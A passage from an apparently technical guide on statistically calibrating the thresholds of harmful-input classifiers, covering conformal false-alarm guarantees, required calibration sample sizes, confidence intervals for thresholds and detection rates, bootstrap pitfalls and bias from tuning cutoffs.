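The proof extends the ranking argument used earlier for the largest of twenty scores. If a new harmless input is exchangeable with the n calibration examples, its score exceeds the r-th largest calibration score with probability at most r/(n + 1). Because r is at most α(n + 1), this probability is at most α.

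The proof doesn't use independence or the shape of the distribution. But the probability covers both the choice of calibration set and the new input, so the guarantee holds on average. Some calibration sets can give a true false-alarm rate well above α as long as others give a rate below it.

An equivalent form of the rule gives each input a p-value:

p(x) = (1 + number of harmless calibration scores ≥ s(x)) / (n + 1)

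The system flags an input when p(x) ≤ α. In the invented set, four harmless examples score above .30, so an input that scores .30 has a p-value of 5/21, or .24. One scores above .50, so an input at .50 gets 2/21, or .095. Any input above .78 gets 1/21, or .048, the lowest p-value possible with this set. The chance that an input is harmless also depends on the base rate and on the scores that harmful inputs get, so a p-value of .048 does not mean a 4.8% chance that the input is harmless.

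If several inputs share a score, the guarantee still holds, but the guard may flag less than the limit allows. Suppose the four highest harmless scores had all been .78. Every limit from 5% to 23% would then give a threshold of .78, because the rule can't separate inputs with the same score. This matters for language models that score inputs in round numbers.

### The rate behind the average

Developers usually deploy one threshold, so their false alarm rate is a single draw from the Beta distribution, not its average. Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas (2026), in *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws*, give an example with thirty calibration scores and a limit that corresponds to 10% false alarms. The conformal threshold is the third largest score. The true false alarm rate is above 15% in about 15% of calibration samples and above 20% in about 4%.

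Statisticians recognized the difference between these guarantees long before conformal prediction. In an early comparison of intervals built from a mean and a standard deviation, Proschan separates those that contain a given share of the population on average from those that contain at least that share in a stated proportion of samples. Vovk shows that a conformal threshold comes with both kinds of guarantee, although the second is for a higher limit. If the developer aims for a rate of ε, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true rate is at most

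E = ε + √(−ln δ / (2n))

This bound is simple but very loose for small samples. With ε = 5%, δ = 5% and n = 20, it gives a false-alarm limit of 32.4%, while the exact calculation gives 13.9%. Even with 999 examples, it gives 8.9%, compared with about 6.2%. A developer using this bound would need about 600 harmless examples to certify any threshold for a 5% limit with 95% confidence, but only 59 with the exact binomial formula, which Vovk also provides.

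Vovk's experiment with a public set of spam and legitimate email shows why the calibration set for a false-alarm limit should contain only harmless examples. With 999 calibration messages of both kinds and a target of 5%, the error rate over eight random splits averaged 5.75% overall, but 3.6% for legitimate email and 9.1% for spam. When Vovk calibrated each class separately, the averages were 5.1% for legitimate email and 5.2% for spam. The rate for legitimate email still ranged from 3.7% to 6.9% across splits, partly because each split also changed the classifier and the test messages.

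Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025) propose a correction for small samples in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*. They work on engineering models, such as models of the pressure on an aircraft's surface, where data for a particular region may be scarce. With 100 calibration examples and a target equivalent to 10% false alarms, they find that around 46% of standard conformal predictors exceed the target and around 10% have an error rate above 14%.

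The correction is to choose the least conservative rank at which the Beta distribution gives the required confidence, which is the same rank the umbrella algorithm would choose. (The published equation for the search has 1 − α where it should have α, so it is safer to program the guarantee itself.) With 100 examples, a 10% limit and 95% confidence, the threshold moves from the tenth largest score to the fifth largest, and the average true rate falls to 5%, half the limit.

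Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues note that the two methods converge as the sample grows. For a 5% limit on false alarms, they do so slowly:

| Harmless examples | Threshold for the average guarantee | Chance that its true rate exceeds 5% | Threshold for 95% confidence | Average true rate at that threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | largest | 36% | none | – |
| 59 | 3rd largest | 43% | largest | 1.7% |
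| 100 | 5th largest | 44% | 2nd largest | 2.0% |
| 500 | 25th largest | 47% | 17th largest | 3.4% |
| 1,000 | 50th largest | 48% | 39th largest | 3.9% |

Under the average guarantee, the chance that the true false alarm rate exceeds the limit rises toward one half as the sample grows, but the size of the excess shrinks. With 1,000 examples, the true rate is rarely above 6.2%, while with 20 it can easily be 10%.

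### How many harmless examples each guarantee needs

The smallest useful calibration set is one that can certify its own largest score. For the average guarantee, 1/(n + 1) must be at most α, so the developer needs

n ≥ 1/α − 1

For the high-confidence guarantee, (1 − α)^n must be at most δ, so they need

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

With 95% confidence, this is roughly 3/α. The table also gives the numbers for a threshold at the second largest score, so that a single bad example can't set it.

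| Limit on false alarms | Average guarantee, largest score | Average guarantee, second largest | 95% confidence, largest score | 95% confidence, second largest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 9 | 19 | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 19 | 39 | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 99 | 199 | 299 | 473 |

For 95% confidence, the protection against one bad example takes nearly 60% more data. Accepting a lower confidence of 90% reduces the requirement for the largest score from 59 to 45 at a 5% limit. (The discussion in Tong and colleagues' paper swaps two of these figures. It gives 45 for a 10% limit with 95% confidence and 29 for a 5% limit with 90% confidence.)

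Hand-made sets are too small to guarantee very strict limits on false alarms. A limit of 0.1%, the refusal rate that Cunningham and colleagues aimed for on WildChat, requires 999 harmless examples for the average guarantee and 2,995 for 95% confidence. With 100 harmless examples, a developer can't certify a limit below 3.0% with 95% confidence. Assuming a shape for the upper tail could reduce the number of examples needed, but the assumption could be wrong.

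Each group that needs its own limit must meet the requirement separately. Vovk gives the example of a predictor with a 5% error rate that is wrong for 10% of men and 0% of women. A guard could stay within 5% overall while flagging a far larger share of harmless prompts in Yoruba than in English. To certify a 5% limit with 95% confidence in each of ten languages, a developer needs 59 harmless examples per language, or 590 in total. That confidence applies to each language individually, not to all ten together. Vovk suggests avoiding groups of fewer than about 100 examples. When the whole set is small, he suggests settling for the average guarantee or giving up formal guarantees.

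### When no threshold qualifies

The invented set is too small to guarantee a 10% limit with 95% confidence. Even with the threshold at .78, the set's highest harmless score, there is a 12.2% chance that the true false alarm rate is above 10%. The umbrella algorithm therefore has no rank to return and must abstain, which means it certifies no threshold.

Software can abstain by returning a threshold that looks like an ordinary result. Ramos and colleagues follow the usual convention in conformal prediction, which sets the threshold to infinity when the required rank is larger than n. A guard with an infinite threshold flags nothing, so it meets any limit on false alarms but catches no attacks, and a developer could deploy it without noticing. For a limit on misses, the same convention gives a threshold of minus infinity, and the guard flags everything. With the eight harmful examples in the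 invented set, that would happen for any limit below 11.1%, even under the average guarantee. It is better for the program to stop with an error that gives the required sample size.

In *Calibrate-Then-Delegate*, Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2026) describe a system in which a low-compute probe scores every input, and a second probe predicts whether it would help to send the input to a model that uses more compute. The system sends the input when the predicted benefit is above a threshold. They calibrate this threshold to limit either the share of inputs sent or the rate of wrong decisions. The system can always meet a limit on the share sent by sending nothing, but there may be no threshold that meets a limit on wrong decisions, in which case the procedure returns no policy.

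A developer can check whether a rule must abstain before collecting any data, because that depends only on the sample size, the limit and the confidence. In the invented case, nine more harmless examples would bring the set to 29, enough to guarantee a 10% limit on false alarms. But the threshold would be the largest of the 29 scores, which can't be lower than .78, so the guard would still catch at most three of the eight harmful inputs.

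If more examples aren't available, the developer can make a weaker claim. At .78, they can certify that the false alarm rate is at most 13.9% with 95% confidence, or at most 10% with 87.8% confidence. They should report the weaker claim as it is and not describe it as meeting the original target.

The guard could also send flagged inputs to a reviewer or a slower classifier instead of blocking them. A threshold of .41 might be reasonable there if the reviewers can handle perhaps 20% of harmless traffic in a bad case. Or the guard could score live traffic without acting on it while people label a random sample. Either way, the developer collects harmless examples from the traffic the guard will face. In the meantime, users depend on whatever other safeguards are in place, so the developer has to weigh the risk of missed attacks against the risk of too many false alarms.

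### ConformalGuard

ConformalGuard, the system that Bista and colleagues tested on phishing emails, applies the conformal rule to classifiers based on language models. The developer fixes the classifier, scores a set of confirmed legitimate emails and gives each new email a p-value. The p-value then determines the action:

| p-value | Action |
| --- | --- |
| above .10 | clear automatically |
| above .01, up to .10 | review by an analyst |
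| above .005, up to .01 | escalate to a specialist |
| .005 or below | block automatically, with the option to reverse |

On average, at most 10% of legitimate emails go to an analyst or beyond, at most 1% go to a specialist or beyond, and at most 0.5% are blocked. Severe actions need more calibration data than mild ones because their limits are lower. With 20 legitimate emails, the lowest possible p-value is .048, so every suspicious email would go to an analyst. Escalating to a specialist requires at least 99 legitimate emails, and automatic blocking requires at least 199.

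Bista and colleagues collected 39,935 emails from public sources and set aside 2,000 legitimate ones for calibration. They compared the conformal threshold with one tuned on a separate validation set, aiming for 1% false alarms with each. One classifier was a fine-tuned version of BERT, which is a small language model. The other two were larger models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, which they prompted for a probability. The harmful class included spam as well as phishing.

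| Classifier | Distinct scores | False alarms, tuned | Caught, tuned | False alarms, conformal | Caught, conformal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT | 1,176 | 0.8% | 99.6% | 0.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 4.0% | 93.8% | 0.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 1.5% | 88.7% | 0.1% | 56.4% |

The conformal threshold met the target for all three classifiers. It made little difference for BERT, whose scores are nearly continuous. For the prompted models it caught fewer harmful emails, particularly with GPT-4o, which Bista and colleagues consider unusable at this setting. With only ten distinct scores, there are few places to put a threshold. GPT-4o's conformal threshold gave the same results for every target from 0.1% to 1%, and Claude's gave the same results for targets of 1% and 5%.

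The comparison probably exaggerates the advantage of the conformal calculation itself. If 4% of legitimate emails score above Claude's tuned threshold, about 68 of the 1,705 in the validation set should have done so, but the target allowed only 17. Chance can't explain a difference that large. A more likely cause is how ties were handled, since a rule that flags emails at the cutoff as well as above it can flag a whole block of equal scores. A difference between the two sets of emails could also have contributed. A tuned threshold that flagged only emails scoring above the cutoff might have come much closer to the target.

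More detailed scores improved detection considerably. When Bista and colleagues ran GPT-4o with some randomness, a single run gave 33 distinct scores, and the conformal threshold caught 28.5% of harmful emails. Averaging three runs gave 105 distinct scores and raised detection to 73.2%, with false alarms still at 0.5%. Averaging requires three times as many model calls.

Breaking ties at random also raised GPT-4o's detection rate, from 56.4% to 80.0%, with about 1.1% false alarms. But chance then influenced the decision for 17.2% of emails, so the same email could be cleared one day and sent to an analyst the next. Bista and colleagues prefer a fixed rule for this reason.

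They also repeated the BERT experiment with smaller calibration sets drawn from the 2,000 emails. The figures are averages with standard deviations:

| Legitimate emails | False alarms | Harmful emails caught |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.6% ± 0.6 | 98.8% ± 1.2 |
| 500 | 0.6% ± 0.3 | 99.4% ± 0.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.6% ± 0.2 | 99.5% ± 0.1 |
| 2,000 | 0.6% ± 0.0 | 99.5% ± 0.0 |

With 100 emails and a 1% target, the conformal threshold is the largest score. The average false-positive rate is the same as with 2,000 emails, but the rate varies more between calibration sets, and in theory 37% of sets of this size give a threshold whose rate exceeds the target. The last row shows zero variation because there was only one full set of 2,000 emails. For independent sets of that size, the Beta distribution gives a standard deviation of about 0.2 percentage points.

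Bista and colleagues recommend collecting at least 1,000 legitimate examples, and having people review everything until then. That many examples is sensible for a 1% target, but far more than a 10% target needs. BERT is also a very easy case because it separates these emails almost perfectly, so an unnecessarily high threshold loses few detections. With a weaker classifier like the invented guard, the detection rate would vary far more between calibration sets.

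### Choosing between the guarantees

The average guarantee suits a team that sets many thresholds. Suppose a company calibrates separate guards for 200 customers, each with its own harmless examples. Some guards will exceed the false-alarm limit and others will fall below it, but the average rate across all of them should be close to the limit or below it. The average guarantee also suits cases where the harm from false alarms is proportional to their number, as with hours of review, because the expected harm then depends only on the average rate. It needs about a third as much data as a guarantee with 95% confidence, and its lower thresholds catch more attacks.

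This guarantee is very weak for any particular guard. With twenty examples and a 5% limit, more than a third of thresholds have a true false-alarm rate above the limit. Half have a rate below 3.4%, but a minority with much higher rates raise the average to 4.8%. A hospital that deploys one guard doesn't benefit from the low rates that other calibration sets would have produced.

The high-confidence guarantee is a better fit for a single guard that blocks users' requests, or for a limit written into a contract, because it covers the threshold the developer will actually use. The main objection is that it makes the guard miss more attacks to prevent an excess of false alarms that may be quite small. With 100 harmless examples and a 5% limit, it moves the threshold from the fifth largest score to the second largest, so a single unusual prompt has more influence on the threshold.

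The 95% confidence guarantee also assumes independent examples, whereas exchangeability is enough for the average guarantee. It leaves a 5% chance of failure, and the company gets no warning when that happens. If a company calibrates twenty guards independently, each with 95% confidence, there is up to a 64% chance that at least one exceeds its false-alarm limit. To be 95% confident about all twenty, it needs about 99.75% confidence for each. At a 5% limit, that takes 117 harmless examples per guard instead of 59.

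Both guarantees stop holding if harmless traffic changes after calibration, and neither limits the number of missed attacks. Both figures come from the same Beta distribution, so a developer with a small set can still calculate them and report them with the threshold. For the invented guard with its threshold at .78, the true false-positive rate is 4.8% on average and at most 13.9% with 95% confidence.

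## Confidence intervals for the threshold and for the detection rate

Besides a bound on the false-alarm rate, a developer may want to know where the threshold would be if they could score every harmless input, and what fraction of attacks the guard will catch at the current threshold. The precision of the first estimate depends on the harmless examples and that of the second on the harmful examples, so each needs its own confidence interval.

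### An interval between two ranks

Suppose the developer wants the threshold that flags exactly 5% of all harmless inputs. This is the true 95th percentile of the harmless scores, which the formula below calls q. Each harmless example scores at or below q with probability p = .95, so the number of examples that do, B, follows a binomial distribution. The k-th lowest score is at or below q if B is at least k, and the l-th lowest is above q if B is less than l. Therefore

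P(b_k ≤ q < b_l) = Σ C(n, j) · p^j · (1 − p)^(n−j), summed over j = k, …, l − 1

The developer picks two ranks for which this sum is at least 95%, and the scores at those ranks are the ends of the confidence interval. *Resampling-free bootstrap inference for quantiles* (2022) points out that the ranks don't depend on the distribution of the scores, so they are the same for every classifier. *Tight Distribution-Free Confidence Intervals for Local Quantile Regression* (2023) extends the method to distributions with ties. *Beyond Point Estimates* (Lehmann and Paromau, 2025) uses the same formula to measure how much a model's accuracy varies between training runs.

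The method works well for the middle of a small sample. With twenty scores, the sixth and fifteenth lowest form a 95.9% confidence interval for the median. In the invented set, that interval is .11 to .27.

Twenty scores are too few to give a 95% confidence interval for the true 95th percentile, q, if both limits must be scores in the sample. The probability that at least one of the twenty scores is above q is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%, so even the interval from the lowest score to the highest would contain q only 64% of the time. No score in the sample can therefore serve as a 95% upper limit. The guard's scores can't exceed 1, so the upper limit is 1, a threshold at which the guard flags nothing.

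The fourth largest of twenty scores is at or below q with probability 98.4%, so it serves as a lower limit. In the invented set that score is .32, so the developer can conclude only that the threshold for 5% false alarms is probably .32 or higher. As the threshold rises from .32 to 1, the guard goes from catching all eight harmful inputs to catching none.

Lehmann and Paromau give the condition for a two-sided interval to exist at confidence 1 − α:

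p^n + (1 − p)^n ≤ α

A 95% confidence interval requires at least 59 scores for the 95th percentile and 299 for the 99th, the same numbers that a high-confidence guarantee requires. With 59 scores, the interval can run from the tenth largest to the largest. With a less extreme percentile or a larger sample, the interval can end below the largest score. *Remarks on statistical aspects of safety analysis of complex systems* gives an example with 100 scores, where the interval from the 85th lowest to the 97th lowest contains the 90th percentile with 95.2% confidence.

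A common shortcut calculates the ranks from a normal approximation. For the 95th percentile of twenty scores, the upper rank comes out as 20.9, which is higher than the number of scores. According to Lehmann and Paromau, the shortcut needs at least 73 scores for this percentile.

The rank method also gives no interval for the difference between two percentiles. A developer who sets separate thresholds for English and Yoruba can calculate an interval for each, but needs another method to estimate how far apart the true thresholds are.

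### Why the bootstrap fails for the largest score

Many developers would use the bootstrap instead. They draw twenty scores at random from the sample, with replacement, so that some scores appear several times and others not at all. They calculate the threshold for this resample, repeat the process thousands of times, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

If the threshold is the largest score, a resample can give only values that are already in the sample:

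| Largest score in the resample | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| .78 | 64% |
| .41 | 24% |
| .36 | 8% |
| .32 or lower | 4% |

In the bootstrap, the threshold never exceeds .78. But if the developer collected twenty new harmless inputs, their largest score would be as likely to exceed the largest of the first twenty as to fall below it. The bootstrap misses the cases where the new largest score is higher.

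A larger sample doesn't help, because a resample of n scores includes the largest with probability 1 − (1 − 1/n)^n, which approaches 63.2% as n grows. *When the bootstrap doesn't work* (2017) reports that the second-largest score is the resample's maximum about 23.3% of the time, so the results stay concentrated on a few values however large the sample. Bickel, Gotze and van Zwet (1997), in *Resampling Fewer Than n Observations*, show that the bootstrap distribution of an extreme doesn't converge to the correct one.

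The resulting interval runs from .32 to .78 for the invented set. For any set of twenty scores without ties, it runs from the fourth largest score to the largest. The developer would report it as a 95% interval, but by the binomial formula it contains the true 95th percentile only 63% of the time.

Calculating the threshold as an interpolated percentile has the same drawback, since no resample can go beyond the highest observed score. Lehmann and Paromau describe a modified bootstrap that extrapolates past it. For a percentile u above n/(n + 1), it uses

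b_n − (b_n − b_(n−1)) · ln((n + 1)(1 − u))

For the 99th percentile of the twenty harmless scores, this gives .78 + .37 × 1.56 = 1.36, a score this guard cannot produce. Removing the input that scored .78 changes the result to .49. The extrapolation depends entirely on the gap between the top two scores, so a single example can determine it.

### What a subsample bootstrap can repair

Bickel and colleagues recommend the m-out-of-n bootstrap, which draws fewer scores than the sample contains. If the developer draws five of the twenty scores without replacement, the subsample includes the largest score, .78, only a quarter of the time. The developer can then use the gap between the largest scores in the subsample and the full sample to model the gap between the largest score in the full sample and the highest score that any harmless input could get.

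The second distance is smaller, because a sample of twenty gets closer to the upper end of the distribution than a sample of five. The developer has to shrink the first distance by a factor τ₅/τ₂₀, where τ describes how fast the gap closes as the sample grows. In the invented set, the largest of five scores is .19 or lower about 2.5% of the time, which is .59 below the maximum. If harmless scores are about equally common all the way up to a sharp upper end, τ is proportional to the sample size, and the upper limit is

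.78 + (5/20) × .59 = .93

If the density of harmless scores falls linearly to zero at the upper end, τ is proportional to the square root of the sample size. The factor is then one half, which gives a limit of 1.08, again impossible. Twenty scores are too few to tell which assumption is right.

Software can estimate τ, but not reliably. Dalitz and Lögler (2024), in *moonboot*, tested this on samples of 100 from a uniform distribution, where τ is proportional to the sample size, so its exponent is 1. The average estimate of the exponent was .68 or .96, depending on which subsample sizes they used. They found that the share of intervals containing the true value also depends on the subsample size. They recommend choosing that size with a rule studied by Bickel and Sakov (2008), in *On the Choice of m in the m out of n Bootstrap*.

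The method's theory assumes that the subsample is large but still a tiny fraction of the sample. A subsample of five from a sample of twenty meets neither condition. The interval in the worked example is also for the highest possible harmless score, while the developer wanted the score that 5% of harmless inputs exceed.

Resampling is more useful for a percentile that has many scores on both sides. Banerjee and Chakrabarty (2025), in *CLT and Edgeworth Expansion for m-out-of-n Bootstrap Estimators of The Studentized Median*, prove that the m-out-of-n bootstrap works for such percentiles under weak assumptions about the tails. Even for these percentiles, the interval between two ranks is simpler and has a guarantee for any sample size, so there is little reason to use anything else with ten to a hundred scores.

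### Three intervals for the detection rate

With the threshold fixed at .78, the guard catches three of the eight harmful inputs, and at .41 it catches seven. If the harmful examples are independent and were not used to set the threshold, the number caught, x, follows a binomial distribution with m trials and success probability d, where m is the number of harmful examples and d is the true detection rate. Three confidence intervals for d are in common use.

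The Clopper-Pearson interval contains every rate that an exact binomial test would not reject. Its lower end is the rate at which the guard would catch x or more with probability 2.5%, and its upper end is the rate at which it would catch x or fewer with probability 2.5%. For 7 of 8, the lower end solves

8 · d^7 · (1 − d) + d^8 = .025

which gives d = 47%. The upper end solves 1 − d^8 = .025, which gives 99.7%.

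The Wilson interval contains every rate d that is within 1.96 standard errors of the measured rate x/m, where the standard error is calculated from d. With r = x/m and z = 1.96, its ends are

(r + z²/(2m) ± z · √(r(1 − r)/m + z²/(4m²))) / (1 + z²/m)

The Jeffreys interval is Bayesian. It starts from a Beta(½, ½) prior for d, which has about the weight of one extra example, half caught and half missed. Updating on the data gives a Beta(x + ½, m − x + ½) distribution, and the interval is the middle 95% of that distribution.

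| Interval (95%) | 7 of 8 caught | 3 of 8 caught |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clopper-Pearson | 47% to 99.7% | 9% to 76% |
| Wilson | 53% to 98% | 14% to 69% |
| Jeffreys | 55% to 99% | 12% to 71% |
| Normal approximation | 65% to 110% | 4% to 71% |

These confidence intervals are all very wide. A guard that catches seven of eight attacks in testing may miss half of them in use. If it caught 70 of 80, the measured rate would be the same, but the Wilson interval would narrow to 78%–93%.

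Clopper-Pearson is the widest of the three because it guarantees at least 95% coverage whatever the true rate is. The other two come close to 95% on average but can fall short for particular rates. For example, a guard that catches 67% of attacks will catch all eight in a sample of eight 4% of the time. The lower end of the Wilson interval is then 68%, which is above the true rate, and that error should happen at most 2.5% of the time. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, recommend Wilson or Jeffreys for small samples. Either works well for describing a result, but a developer who promises a minimum detection rate should use Clopper-Pearson.

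A guarantee of a minimum detection rate needs only a lower confidence limit, so the full 5% chance of error can go on that side. With 95% confidence, the guard catches at least 53% of attacks at a threshold of .41 and at least 11% at .78.

Developers should choose the type of interval before they see the results. If the lower end of a two-sided interval must exceed 50%, the guard with a threshold of 0.41 passes with the Wilson interval but fails with the Clopper-Pearson interval.

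The detection rates differ even though the intervals for the two thresholds overlap, because a guard catches every harmful input at .41 that it catches at .78, plus those that score in between. Four of the eight harmful examples score in between, so the Clopper-Pearson interval for the gain in detection rate from lowering the threshold is 16 to 84 percentage points.

### Why the normal approximation fails

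The normal approximation is the interval most people learn first:

r ± 1.96 · √(r(1 − r)/m)

For 7 detections in 8 examples, the upper end of the 95% Wald interval is 110%. For 8 of 8, the standard error is zero, so the interval is 100% to 100%, even though eight examples can't prove that the classifier never misses. The ordinary bootstrap gives the same interval for 8 of 8, because every resample also has eight detections.

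Suppose a guard catches 90% of attacks. In samples of eight attacks, the nominal 95% interval from the normal approximation contains the true rate only 56% of the time. It fails mostly when the guard catches all eight. The Wilson interval contains the true rate 96% of the time, and the Clopper-Pearson interval 99.5%.

In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested these methods for language model evaluations. They drew 100 true success rates at random between 0 and 1, and simulated 200 datasets for each rate at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 examples. Intervals from the normal approximation and the bootstrap contained the true rate less often than their stated confidence. Even with 100 examples, nominal 95% intervals from the normal approximation contained it only 92.5% of the time. Wilson intervals and Bayesian intervals with a uniform prior came close to the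 stated confidence at every size. With that prior, the 95% interval is 52% to 97% for 7 successes in 8 examples, and 14% to 70% for 3 in 8. The better methods take only a line or two of code and do no worse on large samples, so there is no reason to reserve them for small ones.

None of these formulas corrects for related examples. Bowyer and colleagues also simulated questions in groups, where each group had its own success rate. Only a Bayesian model that included the groups had the right coverage at every sample size. The usual correction to the standard error was not enough for small samples. A developer without such a model should calculate the interval from one example per family, as when setting the threshold.

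The same problems affect measures that combine several counts, such as F1, which combines precision and the detection rate. Bowyer and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals for F1 were too narrow. They recommend a Bayesian calculation from the four counts of correct and incorrect decisions.

### The rule of three

When a test of n independent examples finds no errors, the 95% upper limit e on the error rate comes from the same calculation as the bound for a threshold at the largest harmless score, and there is a quick approximation:

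e = 1 − .05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

This approximation is called the rule of three, and it works because the natural logarithm of .05 is very close to −3. Drug-safety researchers use it when a trial finds no cases of a side effect, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples above 30. In smaller samples, its upper bound is a little too high. For zero errors in twenty examples, the rule gives 15% and the exact formula gives 13.9%. For zero in eight, the figures are 37.5% and 31.2%.

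Replacing .05 in the exact formula gives other confidence levels. For 99% confidence, the limit is about 4.6/n. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends a formula with an adjustable confidence level for early trials, which are often small and mainly about safety.

The rule of three also applies to harmless prompts. If a classifier flagged none of the 250 harmless prompts in XSTest, its false-positive rate on similar prompts could still be 1.2%. Schwarz notes that this result would not establish the false-positive rate for harmless prompts in general.

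This figure is a limit, not an estimate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the rule can make side effects nobody has observed look more frequent than they are. A guard with zero false alarms in 20 examples has a higher limit than one with two in 200, even if the first guard is better, because the smaller test is less informative.

### Which examples still count as a test

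The intervals for the detection rate assume that the harmful examples did not influence the threshold, the classifier's training, or any choice between classifiers, layers or rules. If the developer meets the other conditions and sets the threshold at the highest score of any harmless example, the eight harmful examples can be treated as new inputs, and the interval of 9% to 76% for 3 of 8 detected is valid.

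A developer can easily break this condition without noticing. Suppose the developer sees that a threshold of .78 catches only three attacks, compares alternatives and switches to .41 because it catches seven. The choice of threshold now depends on the harmful examples. The formula still gives 47% to 99.7%, but the developer picked this result because it was good, so the measured rate is probably too high. The size of the overestimate depends on the sample size and on how many thresholds the developer compared. Deleting the harmless input at .78 because the detection rate looks poor has the same effect.

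Conversely, if the developer sets the threshold at .37, just below the lowest harmful score, the harmless examples are the valid test. The guard flags two of the twenty, and the Clopper-Pearson interval for the false-positive rate is 1% to 32%.

Examples used to set the threshold can still provide an upper limit if the developer fixed the rank in advance. The one-sided Clopper-Pearson limit then equals the bound from the Beta distribution, but a two-sided interval would have the wrong lower end.

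A test on separate examples avoids these complications, and even a small one can be decisive. In Schwarz's test on matched pairs, the probe for a version of Llama 3.1 8B flagged 69 of the 70 legitimate requests. The Clopper-Pearson interval for its false-positive rate on such requests therefore has a lower limit of 92%, which is high enough to reject that threshold without a larger test. Schwarz also based the study's conclusions on confidence limits instead of measured rates. For example, a high false-positive rate on the matched pairs counted as a confirmed problem only if the lower limit was above 20%.

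### What to report

Readers need the number of examples in each class, the rule, the rank of the threshold, and an interval for both its position and its error rates. For the invented guard, a complete report fits in a short table:

| Item | Value |
| --- | --- |
| Independent examples | 20 harmless, 8 harmful, no exclusions |
| Rule | largest harmless score, fixed before scoring |
| Threshold and rank | .78, largest of 20 |
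| True 95th percentile of harmless scores | at least .32 with 98% confidence, no upper limit |
| False-positive rate | at most 13.9% with 95% confidence |
| Detection rate | 3 of 8, 95% Clopper-Pearson interval 9% to 76% |
| Earlier use of the harmful examples | none |

Counts are more useful than percentages here because readers can calculate whichever interval they prefer from "3 of 8", but not from "37.5%", which could come from eight examples or eight hundred. If the examples include paraphrases or repeated attempts, the developer should give both the number of rows and the number of independent groups. If the developer used the harmful examples to help choose the threshold, they should describe how in the last row of the table and label the detection rate as a result on tuning data.

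## Tuning the threshold on a few examples of both classes

Developers often tune the threshold when they have no fixed limit on false alarms, or too few examples to certify that the classifier meets one. They try every cutoff on a small labeled set of both classes and keep the one with the best overall score. Even ten labels can help a lot if the old threshold was badly wrong, but the classifier will usually score lower on new inputs than it did on the labeled set.

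### What F1 and Youden's index reward

Youden's index, which W. J. Youden proposed in 1950 for rating diagnostic tests, is the detection rate minus the false-positive rate:

J = d − f

Youden's index, J, is 1 for a perfect guard and 0 for one that flags harmless inputs as often as harmful ones. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of harmful inputs flagged and the share of harmless inputs passed. It equals (1 + J)/2, so maximizing either one gives the same cutoff.

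F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and the detection rate. In terms of counts, it is

F1 = 2·TP / (2·TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of harmful inputs flagged, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of misses.

Both measures implicitly weight misses against false alarms, even if the developer never chose the weights. Youden's index counts a one-percentage-point rise in the miss rate as equal to the same rise in the false-alarm rate. If 1 input in 1,000 is harmful, this treats a single miss as 999 times as bad as a single false alarm.

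How heavily F1 weighs false alarms against missed harmful inputs depends on the mix of examples. In the invented set, a threshold of .36 gives the best F1. If the developer had 200 harmless examples instead of 20, with scores spread in the same way, the best threshold would be .41, because any given threshold would produce ten times as many false alarms for the same eight harmful inputs. The threshold that maximizes Youden's index would still be .36. A developer who maximizes F1 on a set where a quarter or half of the examples are harmful therefore gets a lower threshold than they would by maximizing it on real traffic, where harmful inputs are rarer.

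### Several cutoffs nearly tie

Moving the threshold changes the counts only when it crosses an example's score, so ranges of thresholds give the same result. Each range below includes its lower end but not its upper end.

| Threshold | False alarms | Misses | Accuracy | F1 | Youden's index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| .32 to .36 | 3 | 0 | 89.3% | .842 | .850 |
| .36 to .38 | 2 | 0 | 92.9% | .889 | .900 |
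| .38 to .41 | 2 | 1 | 89.3% | .824 | .775 |
| .41 to .55 | 1 | 1 | 92.9% | .875 | .825 |
| .55 to .62 | 1 | 2 | 89.3% | .800 | .700 |
| .78 to .81 | 0 | 5 | 82.1% | .545 | .375 |

The threshold ranges starting at .36 and .41 have the same accuracy. The lower range's F1 is .014 higher, but one more harmless example scoring .40 would reverse their order. Removing the harmful example at .38 would also make the higher range the best by both F1 and Youden's index. A developer who places the threshold in the middle of the best range would then move it from .37 to .48.

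The harmless input at .78, which set the threshold when the threshold was the largest harmless score, has no effect here. The best range is .36 to .38 with or without it. The tuned threshold still depends on single examples, but now they are the ones with scores near the boundary between the classes.

When a range of thresholds ties for best, software still returns a single number, often the lowest or highest in that range. The developer should choose a tie-breaking rule in advance, and the middle of the range is a reasonable default.

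### Why the best score found is too good

For a threshold fixed in advance, the measured Youden's index Ĵ(t) is correct on average. A developer who tunes reports the highest Ĵ(t) over all thresholds, which tends to occur where chance has favored the guard. If t̂ is the threshold they pick, then

E[max Ĵ(t)] ≥ max J(t) ≥ J(t̂)

The reported value is on average at least as high as the best value any threshold could achieve, and the chosen threshold may do worse than that.

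The effect is easiest to see with a guard that scores inputs at random. Its true index is 0 at every threshold. With one example of each class, the harmful example scores higher half the time, and a threshold between the two scores then has a measured index of 1. The other half of the time, the best measured index is 0, so the best measured index averages .5. With eight examples per class the average is still .26, and with a hundred it is .08.

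In the invented set, the developer can estimate the exaggeration by leaving out one example at a time. They tune the threshold on the other 27, put it in the middle of the best range and check whether the guard classifies the left-out example correctly. In this test, the guard misses the harmful input at .38 and raises false alarms at .36, .41 and .78. F1 falls from .889 to .778, and Youden's index from .900 to .725. The guard had classified the harmless input at .36 and the harmful one at .38 correctly only because the threshold had been tuned on them.

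### Evidence from medical tests

Medical researchers have studied this problem for decades, because in many studies they use the same patients to choose a test's cutoff and to report its accuracy. In their terms, sensitivity is the detection rate and specificity is the share of healthy people who test negative.

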